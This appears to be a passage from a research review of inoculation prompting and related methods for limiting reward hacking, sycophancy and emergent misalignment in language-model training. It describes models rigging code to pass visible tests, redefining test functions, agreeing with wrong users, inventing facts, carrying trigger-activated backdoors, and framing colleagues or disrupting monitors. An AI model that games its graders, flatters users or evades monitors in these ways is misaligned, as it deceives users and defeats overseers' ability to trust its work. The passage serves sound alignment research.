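Betley's models stayed largely well behaved when the users in their training data had asked for insecure code. Inoculation prompting turns such requests into a training method. Developers whose training data contain an unwanted behaviour ask for that behaviour in the training prompts, leave the answers unchanged, and drop the request after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method separately and published it in October 2025, both under the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

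The table shows how the method changes one training example, adapted from a programming problem that Wichers and colleagues used.

| Stage | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Write a function that returns the first item of each list. For the lists (1, 2) and (3), it should return 1 and 3. | A function that returns 1 and 3 whatever lists it receives |
| Inoculated training | The same, plus an instruction to write code that works only on this test and fails on all other inputs | The same function |
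| Use after training | A new problem and its test, with no added instruction | Ideally, a function that works on any input |

The rigged function passes the one visible test but doesn't solve the problem. A model trained on the first row learns to cheat on an ordinary request, while a model trained on the second learns to cheat when told to, which leaves open whether it will cheat when nobody asks it to. Both groups used supervised fine-tuning.

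### Learning one habit out of two

In their simplest demonstration, Tan and colleagues taught GPT-4.1 two harmless habits by fine-tuning it on solutions to short mathematics problems, rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model also used Spanish and capitals in unrelated conversations. When every training prompt included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards answered in English, often in capitals, although no training answer had been in English. When the instruction was to capitalise instead, the model answered in Spanish in normal letters.

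The separation was imperfect. GPT-4.1 learned capitalisation less well when the prompts asked for Spanish. In a repeat with Qwen2.5-7B, 75% of the answers were in capitalised English when the test prompt asked the model to be concise, but only 35% were when it didn't.

Tan and colleagues then tried to prevent emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause it: insecure code, answers that exploit the scoring of low-stakes tasks, and unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced misaligned answers to Betley's eight open questions in all three cases. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strong inoculation prompt lowered the rate of misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters.

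However, the inoculated GPT-4.1 models still wrote insecure code, exploited low-stakes tasks and expressed odd tastes without the prompt. Tan and colleagues suggest that this happened because the added sentence described malice in general rather than the narrow behaviour. In terms of the drift hypothesis, inoculation reduced the widening but left the original exploit in place. The eight questions also mainly reveal hostility, so the result is weak evidence of whether the models had become more honest.

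### What the prompt has to say

To test whether any change of prompt between training and testing would have this effect, Tan and colleagues trained models on insecure code with four different additions to the prompt. The sentence about malice worked, and so did a description of a model whose code often contains subtle errors. A placebo with nearly the same wording, which said only that users often ask for code, did not work, and neither did a meaningless string of characters.

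Small differences in wording still mattered. Prompts that included the word "malicious" reduced misalignment almost to zero, while "You are evil" was clearly less effective. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that they had told to love owls. After training, the model named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. Training prompts about loving owls and about hating owls both prevented the increase, but one about loving birds did not. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more here than the attitude the prompt expressed.

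Tan and colleagues tested whether a prompt can work through an association that the model has only just learned. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when the prompt said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers alone. When the prompts in this second stage described a helpful assistant, the model began to answer in German as Bob too. When they said "You are Alice" or explicitly asked for German, it kept answering in Spanish as Bob. But "You are Alice" gave no protection when the researchers skipped the first stage.

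Since the words were the same each time, the protection must have come from what the model learned in the first stage. It may have come from more than a link between Alice and German, because the model had also learned that its language should depend on the name in the prompt. In a second version, Alice used capitals and Bob spoke Spanish. Bob's name worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish, but Alice's name worked less well than a request for capitals.

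### Reward hacking and sycophancy

Wichers and colleagues asked whether a model can learn a useful skill from flawed data without also learning the flaw. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B on programming problems whose answers were all rigged to pass the visible test. They counted a program as correct if it also passed two hidden tests. Models trained with any of four requests to cheat wrote correct programs more often than models trained normally, even when the researchers told the normally trained models at test time to write a general solution. Irrelevant instructions, such as one not to use C#, worked much less well than the requests to cheat.

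With two of the four requests, the model wrote more correct programs after training than before, although the training data contained no honest solutions. The improvement is less surprising because the starting model had not been trained to follow instructions and could learn to do so, along with correct syntax, from rigged programs. In Mixtral, which already followed instructions, the improvement was slight.

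To test sycophancy, the researchers trained Gemma 2B on 1,000 conversations in which the model praises a user and confirms their correct solution to a problem about greatest common divisors. Ordinary training on this data also made the model agree with wrong solutions. Most instructions to treat the user as correct reduced this when added to the training prompts, usually with a small loss of accuracy. But the effect depended on the exact wording, and "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Instructions to praise the user made the trained model praise users less, but most left it just as likely to agree with a mistake.

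Wichers and colleagues measured accuracy on problems for which the user had proposed no solution, so their results don't show how often the model corrected a user who was wrong. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* examined this on a rebuilt version of the task. Requests placed after the user's message reduced agreement by 20.9 percentage points on average, but the models corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of answers under every condition. Instead they refused, gave no usable answer, or seemed to disagree while keeping the user's false result, so a model can score as less sycophantic without becoming more truthful.

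In one of the other two experiments, every restaurant review in the training data that mentioned ambiance had a high rating. Stating this pattern in the training prompt prevented most of the accuracy loss that Llama 3 8B otherwise showed on reviews where the pattern was reversed. In the other experiment, a model learned from Reddit replies that were both persuasive and abusive. Four of the five training prompts that requested abuse made the model's later replies less abusive and slightly more persuasive.

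### Less left to learn

Both groups propose that training on a behaviour puts less pressure on the model to change in general when the prompt already explains that behaviour. In the simple model of imitation used earlier, each training step pushes towards an answer in proportion to 1 − π, where π is the probability that the model would already give that answer. If the model would write the rigged function 1% of the time, the push is 0.99, but if a request to cheat raises that to 80%, the push falls to 0.2.

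An appendix by Wichers and colleagues turns the idea into a formula. Let b be how often the starting model shows a behaviour under ordinary prompts, e how often it does so when the inoculation prompt asks for it, and t how often the training answers show it. If training succeeds fully, it moves the behaviour from e to t under the inoculation prompt. Some share k of that change carries over to ordinary prompts, where the behaviour ends at

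b + k × (t − e).

Suppose an exploit starts at 5%, appears in 90% of the training answers, and has a k of 0.8.

| Added instruction | Exploit with the instruction, before training | Exploit without it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 5% | 73% |
| Weak request | 50% | 37% |
| Strong request | 90% | 5% |

The same formula applies to skills that developers want the model to learn. Suppose a skill starts at 40% and training aims for 80%. If the instruction doesn't affect the skill, it ends at 72%, but if the instruction alone raises it to 70%, it ends at only 48%. A good inoculation prompt therefore makes the exploit much more frequent but has little effect on the skill.

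Inoculation prompting sometimes cannot block one trait without blocking another that usually accompanies it. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were both playful and brief. When the training prompts asked for brevity, the model learned nearly all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. But when the answers were empathetic and playful, asking for playfulness also prevented the model from learning empathy, because playful answers tend to be empathetic anyway. Developers might face the same problem if they asked for flattery to keep a model from learning it, but still wanted the model to learn friendliness.

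Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, derive a related result from the formula for the best policy. In their version, inoculation subtracts from an answer's score

β × log(probability with the request ÷ probability without it).

In the worked example at β = 0.25, overclaiming scores 0.5 points more than honesty. A request that multiplies the odds of overclaiming over honesty by about 7.4 cancels that advantage. If the request leaves the odds of fabrication over honesty unchanged, and everything the model learns carries over to ordinary prompts, training ends with 73% honest, 7% overclaiming and 20% fabricated answers, compared with 50%, 37% and 14% without inoculation.

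Fabrication becomes more common because it no longer competes with overclaiming. A real request to overclaim would probably also produce some fabrication, which would weaken this side effect. Still, the calculation shows why developers can't assume that a prompt about a mild exploit protects against a serious one that the judge also rewards.

Bhalla and colleagues also tested the method on overconfidence, one of the mild exploits in the drift hypothesis. They rewrote answers to 5% of the training prompts to make Llama-3.1-8B overconfident, then added inoculation prompts during preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The inoculation prompts substantially reduced overconfidence and other planted traits, such as formality.

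### Choosing a prompt

The formula predicts that the more strongly a prompt produces a behaviour before training, the less of that behaviour will remain afterwards. If so, developers could compare candidate prompts on the starting model and avoid many expensive training runs. Wichers and colleagues measured the correlation between how strongly each prompt produced a behaviour and how well the prompt inoculated the model against it.

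| Experiment | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking (Mixtral) | 0.57 |
| Sycophancy | 0.57 |
| Abusive replies | 0.69 |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.90 |

The squared correlation, which is the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for, is about 80% for the reviews but only about a third for reward hacking and sycophancy, the two behaviours most relevant to drift. The comparison also included neutral and irrelevant instructions, which neither produce the behaviour nor inoculate against it, so part of each correlation may only reflect the difference between instructions that request the behaviour and those that don't. In the sycophancy experiment, no instruction worked unless it had made the starting model more sycophantic, but three that made it much more sycophantic inoculated poorly. The rule is therefore better for rejecting bad prompts than for finding the best one.

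The rule failed in the main reward hacking experiment. None of the requests made the untrained Qwen 2 model cheat, so under the rule they should have worked no better than an irrelevant instruction, yet all of them inoculated the model to some degree. Wichers and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's inability to follow instructions, but that doesn't explain why the requests worked.

### Explanation or cue

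The model may instead learn during training to connect the exploit with the prompt. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) suggests that inoculation works by quickly creating this connection, which reduces the pressure on the model to learn the behaviour in general. The paper also warns that a model can tie anything it learns to a fixed phrase in its training prompts, whatever the phrase means, so that removing the phrase suppresses useful habits as well as harmful ones.

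This corresponds to a smaller k in the formula. At k = 0.3, even the irrelevant instruction in the table would leave the exploit at about 30%, but the useful skill would reach only 52%. A researcher who measured only the exploit might conclude that the instruction's meaning had kept it low, when the cause was poor transfer.

Riché and Warncke repeated or adapted seven experiments from the two papers and found signs of this in several. In the insecure-code experiment, one irrelevant prompt considerably reduced misalignment, and varying the inoculation prompt's wording removed its benefit. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, a fixed inoculation prompt suppressed both habits, while irrelevant prompts had no such effect on either. They trained each model only once, used weaker models than GPT-4.1, and could not determine how much of the effect comes from cues.

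Other results suggest that cues are only part of the explanation. Wichers and colleagues estimated k for GPT-4.1 mini from 32 combinations of traits and prompts and found it consistently close to 1, so nearly everything the model learned carried over to ordinary prompts. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* found that real inoculation prompts reduced misalignment more than placebos did. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time, which wouldn't happen if the model had only learned to misbehave when it saw that prompt.

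Inoculation can also work without a prompt. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small set of extra parameters, called an adapter, to produce the unwanted behaviour. They attached it to a model, kept it fixed while they trained the model on flawed data, and then removed it. Across nine set-ups, this suppressed the behaviour more on average than inoculation prompts did, but the model also kept less of what it was supposed to learn. An adapter filled with random numbers had almost no effect. The method also suppressed hate speech, which prompts had failed to do because the starting model refused to write hate speech on request.

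An adapter makes the behaviour likely during training without giving the model a reason or permission for it, and that seems to be enough. One of Wichers's co-authors reached a similar view in the discussion under *Inoculation prompting*, the joint announcement of the two papers. The co-author now thinks the prompt works mainly by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training creates no pressure to strengthen a cheating persona. The original theory was that a request to cheat keeps the model obedient, because cheating then follows instructions.

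### Requests and excuses

These experiments show that how far dishonesty spreads depends on more than which answers a judge rewards. The same insecure code made GPT-4.1 broadly misaligned or left it mostly unaffected, depending on one sentence in the training prompts. If drift occurs, the meaning the training context gives an exploit may matter as much as the exploit itself. This fits the character account of Marks and colleagues, but the results with adapters suggest that meaning may be just one way to make a behaviour unsurprising. And the sentence that worked best for Tan and colleagues told the model that it was malicious, which gave no innocent reason for the behaviour.

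Welsh's experiments suggested that excuses make further wrongdoing easier for people, who can then repeat an act and still feel honest. Inoculated models are similar in that they kept writing insecure code while behaving well elsewhere. But people can extend an excuse to the next temptation, whereas developers remove the inoculation prompt before anyone uses the model. Dubiński and colleagues found that the protection is weaker if a later prompt resembles the inoculation prompt.

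Developers also have to know which exploit to ask for. Mallen, another co-author of the paper by Wichers and colleagues, points out that their best prompts assume that developers know how the model will cheat. This is a serious limitation when developers don't know the judge's errors, but it matters less for a familiar bias. For example, developers may know that raters reward overconfidence even if they can't tell which answers are overconfident. They could then ask for overconfidence in every prompt, including those whose answers are carefully worded.

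The evidence on such mixed data is conflicting. Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen 2 on a mixture of half rigged and half correct programs, with a request to cheat added to every prompt. Every request they tried still left the model better at programming than before training. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a mixture in which the code was insecure only if the prompt contained a secret trigger. The sentence about malice alone did little to stop the trigger from causing misalignment. Adding that the malice appeared only in response to an unusual token, which made the description true of every example, worked much better.

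## Inoculation under reinforcement learning and what it leaves behind

In supervised fine-tuning, the training answers stay the same whatever the added prompt asks for. Under reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so a prompt that asks for an exploit makes the exploit more common, and the grader rewards it more often. If a model uses an exploit in one answer in 10,000 and the prompt raises this to one in 100, the chance that a group of 16 answers contains the exploit rises from about 0.2% to 15%. Developers who inoculate this way accept that the model will probably learn to cheat in training, and hope that the cheating won't spread. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic already uses the method in training Claude. Two groups have tested it on models that anyone can download, and their results disagree.

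### Two tests on open models

Jose and Stastny added one of two endings to the prompt that described the exploits to Llama 3.3 70B. In one, they told the model that its only goal was to pass the grading script. In the other, they asked it to hack whenever it could, because this would reveal weaknesses in their training tasks, and called hacking helpful and aligned in this case. The models learned to hack, but their misalignment scores ended close to those of models that had never hacked.

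Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained Olmo 7B six times, varying what they added to the prompt. Some additions asked for or permitted hacking, others discouraged it, one was neutral, and one run had no addition. The model learned to hack in every run, and soonest when the prompt asked for it. Inoculation had no clear benefit. The highest rates of framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor came from runs with inoculation prompts, although the team also counts prompts that condemn hacking as inoculation prompts.

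The simplest explanation for the disagreement is chance. The institute did one run per prompt, whereas Jose and Stastny did five per condition and still saw considerable variation. The institute's runs also had less misalignment for inoculation to prevent. They used a KL penalty of 0.02, and the institute later found that it could expect somewhat more misalignment without one. Its strict judge would also have missed any improvement in milder misconduct, which Jose and Stastny's ratings covered.

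The models may also have understood the exploits differently. The institute's models often left the cheat out of their reasoning when trained with a KL penalty. If a model has memorised a trick without representing it as cheating, permission to cheat would change little. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by repeating each of the six runs several times without the penalty.

In Jose and Stastny's experiment, too, there was little misalignment for inoculation to prevent, since hacking raised the average misalignment score by only 0.033 without the monitor test.

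### Inoculating with documents

An inoculation prompt protects a model only when the developer controls the training prompts. Jose and Stastny tested whether developers could inoculate a model in advance by changing what it believes about reward hacking. They generated about 56,000 documents (about 200 million tokens) in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses in their training tasks. One was a fictional magazine essay dated 2035 about how the AI industry came to value loopholes. They trained Llama on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones, then put it through the same reinforcement learning without an inoculation prompt.

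After training on the documents, the model spoke more favourably of reward hacking than the original Llama did, and it relied on the invented facts more often in related tasks. It also defended those facts more often when another model argued against them over four turns, or when the prompt warned that it had just been trained on something false. When shown examples of cheating from the training runs, it approved of them more.

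Yet the model trained on documents ended up more misaligned. The four runs that started from it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while the five ordinary hacking runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Of the 126 ways to divide the nine runs into groups of four and five, only the actual one gives a difference this large (p = 0.008). The models trained on documents also scored worse on each of the ten measures.

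Part of this gap existed before any reinforcement learning, because the documents alone had raised the score on the monitor test from about 0 to 0.9. The table does not include that test.

| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 |
| Llama trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 |

The rise that accompanied hacking was therefore about four times as large in the model that approved of hacking. When the researchers trained that model on tasks without the flaws, its score reached only 0.334, so most of the increase depended on the hacking.

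Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the model's existing association between reward hacking and misalignment. This is plausible, because even a document defending hacking has to discuss the idea that hacking is dangerous. The 2035 essay, for example, opens with the old view of loopholes as a warning before rejecting it.

A second experiment shows that training on documents can affect how hacking generalises. The researchers generated 19,000 documents in which AI systems that exploit loopholes also judge actions by their consequences. Learning to hack did not noticeably change the original Llama's answers to ethical questions. After the model was trained on these documents, learning to hack made it reason much more from consequences. Training on documents could apparently create a new association with hacking but not remove an old one.

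They may have failed because there were too few of them, since two hundred million tokens is very little compared with the trillions in a model's original training. The experiment also used only one model and one set of tasks. Still, the result is a warning that a model's statements about an exploit are a poor guide to how learning that exploit will change it. A developer who tested this model for drift by asking it about reward hacking, or by having it judge its own cheating, would have wrongly concluded that inoculation had worked.

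### Misbehaviour that returns with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues examined three ways of preventing or repairing emergent misalignment: mixing bad data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation. All three reduced misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but misbehaviour could return when a prompt resembled the training context, a pattern called conditional misalignment. The table gives rates of misaligned answers from four of their experiments.

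| Remedy | Cue in the test prompt | Without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing 20% insecure code with ordinary conversations (GPT-4.1) | Write the answer as a Python string | At most 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Training on 10,000 ordinary conversations after insecure code (GPT-4o) | Write the answer as a Python string | 0.1% or less | 0.41% |
| Inoculation against false trivia answers (GPT-4.1) | The inoculation prompt | Close to zero | 21.6% |
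| Inoculation against a hidden Hitler persona (GPT-4.1) | The inoculation prompt | 6% | 13% |

Later training on good data worked best by a wide margin. The cue still raised the rate of misaligned answers several times over, but only to 0.41%, or about one answer in 240. Most of the eight questions produced no appreciable misalignment.

Mixing is the most relevant to ordinary training, where a judge rewards some exploits and a lot of honest work. Oddly, misalignment on individual questions sometimes peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell as the share grew.

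A prompt can trigger misaligned answers without asking for bad behaviour. The researchers used the sentence about a malicious, evil assistant to inoculate GPT-4.1 while training it on insecure code. The resulting model also gave misaligned answers under the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". That prompt didn't have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

The experiment on the Hitler persona produced even less predictable cues. Its training data included 90 individually harmless answers, such as one about a favourite composer, that together matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler in 31% of answers when a question used the same formatting instruction as those 90. After inoculation with a prompt about adopting an unexpected character when role-playing, the model almost never called itself Hitler under plain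 prompts. It did so nearly every time when the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, and fairly often when they told it never to adopt unexpected characters. With a differently worded inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases of that prompt brought the persona back.

The trivia experiment bears most directly on honesty because its training answers were confident falsehoods. Under the inoculation prompt, false answers were limited to trivia questions, and all other answers were to be truthful and helpful. When the prompt was restored, the model still gave misaligned answers to questions that weren't trivia.

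Dubiński and colleagues used this experiment to imitate two features of reinforcement learning. First, they trained GPT-4.1 on false answers it had written under the inoculation prompt, instead of answers written by Qwen3-32B. The misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%, and two similar but harmless prompts no longer caused any misalignment. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. Second, they trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers that came with written reasoning, often to the effect that the user wanted a wrong answer. The rate was 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning. Training on the same answers with the reasoning removed gave a rate of 6.3%, so the reasoning accounts for only part of the improvement.

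Inoculation may therefore leave less behind under reinforcement learning, where models write their own answers and often reason first. No open experiment has shown this directly. Jose and Stastny measured misalignment in separate test scenarios and do not report what happened when the inoculation prompt was restored.

### How much of the benefit comes from the changed prompt

If misbehaviour returns when a prompt used in training is restored, it may have disappeared because that prompt was removed. Riché and Warncke raise this objection in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. Researchers train an inoculated model under one prompt and test it under another, but they often train and test the comparison model under the same prompt. Any habit tied to the training prompt will then look weaker in the inoculated model, even if the prompt's meaning had no effect.

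Their most telling comparison involved no inoculation. They trained one Qwen2.5 model on insecure code under its default system prompt and another under "You are a helpful assistant", then tested both under the second prompt. The model trained under the default prompt gave fewer misaligned answers, although both prompts are bland. The same happened when they trained models on bad medical advice and on reward hacking in harmless tasks.

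Riché and Warncke then replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of paraphrases, so that the model could not tie its behaviour to one phrase. When they trained a model on answers that were both French and playful and inoculated against playfulness, paraphrasing restored most of the French and only a little of the playfulness, as developers would want. But in the reward hacking experiment, as with insecure code, paraphrasing removed most of the protection against misalignment.

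Paraphrasing may weaken real inoculation too, so this doesn't prove that the protection came from the phrase alone. Riché and Warncke attribute only part of the measured benefit to the changed prompt, and say that inoculation that works well does so mainly by targeting the unwanted behaviour.

The objection is weaker against Jose and Stastny's result. They trained both the ordinary and the inoculated hackers under a long prompt describing the exploits, so both groups faced unfamiliar prompts when tested. The training prompts differed mainly in the few sentences at the end. Those sentences could still have become a cue, but the change of prompt alone can't explain why one group scored lower.

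### Predicting which prompts bring it back

Developers can't test every prompt, so it would help to know which ones are risky. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether a model's internal activity predicts this better than a prompt's wording does. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of bad advice, including medical and legal, with the "malicious, evil assistant" inoculation prompt. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt.

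For a range of test prompts, they recorded the model's internal state just before it began to answer and measured how close this was to its average state on the inoculated training examples. They compared this with a standard measure of how similar the prompts were in meaning. The table shows the rank correlation of each measure with how often a prompt brought back the suppressed behaviour, which in the second experiment was writing in capital letters.

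| Behaviour and model | Similarity of internal state | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14 billion parameters | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, 7 billion parameters | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, 14 billion parameters | 0.92 | −0.19 |

This could help explain why harmless or even opposite instructions sometimes act as triggers, since the model may represent them much as it represents the inoculation prompt. But the evidence is only correlational, and some of the correlation may come from the model simply following instructions. The test prompts included direct requests for bad advice, and the count of misaligned answers included any that the original model would also have given. Even so, a developer who knows the inoculation prompt could start by testing the prompts that the model represents most similarly to it.

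### Repairing an inoculated model

Gautam and Shah (2026) propose removing the trigger with consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way whether or not a misleading addition is present. They had an inoculated model answer about 200 questions without the inoculation prompt, then added the prompt to the same questions and fine-tuned the model to give its earlier answers.

They tried this on three models that they had trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports. With the inoculation prompt restored, 29–40% of answers were misaligned before the repair and almost none were after it. Fine-tuning on 200 ordinary instructions instead helped only partly. The repair also worked on paraphrases of the prompt and on indirect cues, such as a request to talk like a sports professional and skip the disclaimers, which now produced misaligned answers at most 3% of the time. The main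 exception was the explicit "malicious, evil" prompt, which still had some effect on models trained on bad medical or financial advice.

The repair, consistency training, takes little compute, but it copies the model's behaviour under plain prompts, including its faults. Tan's inoculated models still wrote insecure code without being asked, and this training would leave that habit in place.

In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues change the training data instead. In standard inoculation, every example carries the same prompt, so nothing in the data shows how the model should behave without it. Their selective version adds the inoculation prompt only to examples that contain or might contain the unwanted behaviour. Examples that a classifier labels clean with high confidence get varied prompts, some neutral, some irrelevant and some that forbid the behaviour.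 If clean examples are scarce, developers can repeat them. In the main experiments, repetition raised their share of the data from 5% to 25%.

Across five pairs of wanted and unwanted traits, one of which involved sycophancy, this reduced the unwanted trait to about the level seen in models trained only on clean data, as long as the prompt did not ask for it. The models also kept more of what they were supposed to learn. By design, the exact inoculation prompt still triggered the unwanted trait. Pairing that prompt with some clean answers made it a less reliable trigger, and adding a password to it gave developers a phrase they could block after release.

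When bad examples were mistaken for clean ones and left without the inoculation prompt, the unwanted behaviour came back, but adding the prompt to clean examples did little harm. Developers should therefore inoculate any example they are unsure about. The mildest exploits are hard to rule out, because only a well-informed checker can confirm that an answer omits no important evidence. But only a small share of the data has to be confirmed as clean, and developers could perhaps afford to have experts check it.

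### Penalising or discarding exploits

Inoculation lets a model exploit the judge and tries to limit the consequences. A more direct approach is to detect exploits and stop rewarding them, so that the model learns less cheating that could spread. *Steering RL Training* compares the two approaches in an experiment with Qwen3-4B. The model could solve programming problems or cheat by redefining the function that ran the tests. In every run without countermeasures, it discovered this cheat after about 80–100 steps, and afterwards it cheated on 79% of test problems.

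The experiment either subtracted a penalty from the score of any answer a detector flagged, or discarded flagged answers so that the model learned nothing from them. When the detector was perfect, hacking stayed near 0% with the penalty and at 0.9% with discarding. The models also became better programmers than a model trained on the same problems without the flaw. Discarding was slightly less effective because it didn't discourage related behaviour, such as redefining the tests while also giving a correct solution.

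When flagged answers were penalized, a detector that was right 90% of the time allowed an average of 15% hacking, because one of the three runs learned to cheat. Less accurate detectors reduced programming ability. Penalizing flagged answers did more damage than discarding them, because it also punished honest answers that were flagged by mistake.

Inoculation prompts gave only modest protection in the same experiment. Once the prompt was gone, some runs rarely cheated and others cheated almost constantly. The prompt that protected best also reduced programming ability the most. These results don't contradict Jose and Stastny, who measured whether cheating spread to other behaviour, not whether the cheating itself continued. *Steering RL Training* did not test for wider misalignment.

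*Countdown-Code* reports a similar trade-off. Penalties and inoculation both kept hacking below 20%, and inoculation suppressed it faster. But inoculation also reduced the share of problems the model really solved, and that share only partly recovered. Penalties preserved performance better, as did removing examples of cheating from the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning began. With those examples removed, hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the true success rate reached about 78%. All these methods require some information about which answers are exploits, which a developer with a fallible judge may lack.

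A larger follow-up to *Steering RL Training* had less encouraging results for penalties. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) did ten runs of each kind and trained for twice as many steps. When they only penalised answers flagged by a realistic detector, the model still learned to cheat in most runs. An artificial detector that made random errors worked better than realistic ones of similar or higher accuracy, because random errors have no pattern for a model to exploit.

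Their scoring rules show why even an imperfect detector can be enough. A program that ran earned 0.5 points, passing the tests earned another 3, and a flagged answer lost 3. With a detector that is right 90% of the time, cheating earns on average

0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points.

An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points,

where the last term covers honest answers flagged by mistake. Honesty pays better here, but if honest attempts succeeded only 15% of the time, they would earn 0.65 points and cheating would win. This fits another of their findings. On easier problems, only 60% of runs without a detector learned to cheat, compared with all of them on the hard ones.

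Wong and colleagues also tested improved designs on two milder exploits. In one task, patients suggested a diagnosis that was wrong half the time. A correct answer earned one point, but agreeing with a wrong suggestion still earned half a point. The model became more sycophantic even though correct answers earned more. A simple penalty based on the model's internal activity did nothing to prevent this. The researchers then made the detector flag more answers, replaced some hard questions with easier ones, and discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them. Sycophancy fell by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the biased reward, while performance fell by 1.2 points. When a stronger language model acted as the detector and flagged answers were penalised, with the other two changes kept, sycophancy fell by 23.2 points with no loss of performance.

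In the other task, the model wrote short biographies and was rewarded for detail, so it invented facts. The improved language-model detector reduced invention by 86.2 points, but the improved one based on internal activity reduced it by only about 9. Wong and colleagues stress that better detectors don't replace careful design of the training tasks. All three of their tasks had a known flaw and an answer key for measuring it, whereas real exploits are more varied.

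### Describing the judge to the model

When developers know that a judge is unreliable but can't detect its individual mistakes, they could describe its quality in the prompt. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) label each training example with a description of the judge, then use the model with a label describing a better judge than any in training. Unlike an inoculation prompt, the label contains no request for bad behaviour. They hope the model learns how answers depend on the judge and extends the pattern to an ideal judge.

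They tested this on sycophancy with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model had to say whether it was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point. Accepting one earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the judge was, which the label stated. If the levels were evenly spread, accepting a wrong answer also earned 1 point on average, so the reward favored neither response for a model trained without labels. That model accepted 47.9% of wrong answers after training, almost exactly as many as before.

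The model trained with labels accepted only 21.6% when the label described a judge with no suggestibility, and its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5% without labels. Randomly shuffled labels had no such benefit, so the extra text alone can't explain the result. These figures are averages over nine runs. In six of them the model learned to use the label, and in the other three it remained about as sycophantic as before.

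In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant. Given the label "UNBIASED", the model treated opposing sides even-handedly in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model did so in 82.0% of cases, so the labels recovered a little under half of the loss caused by the slanted data.

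Both experiments used simple tasks and labels that were accurate by construction. Real developers would have to estimate how suggestible each judge was, and they could not write a label for a weakness they didn't know about. The method also encourages a model to adapt its honesty to its judge, much as the late o3 checkpoint adapted to its beliefs about the grader. In the addition task, the model accepted more wrong answers as the label described a more suggestible judge. A model trained this way could be honest under the ideal label and still flatter anyone it thought was easily persuaded.
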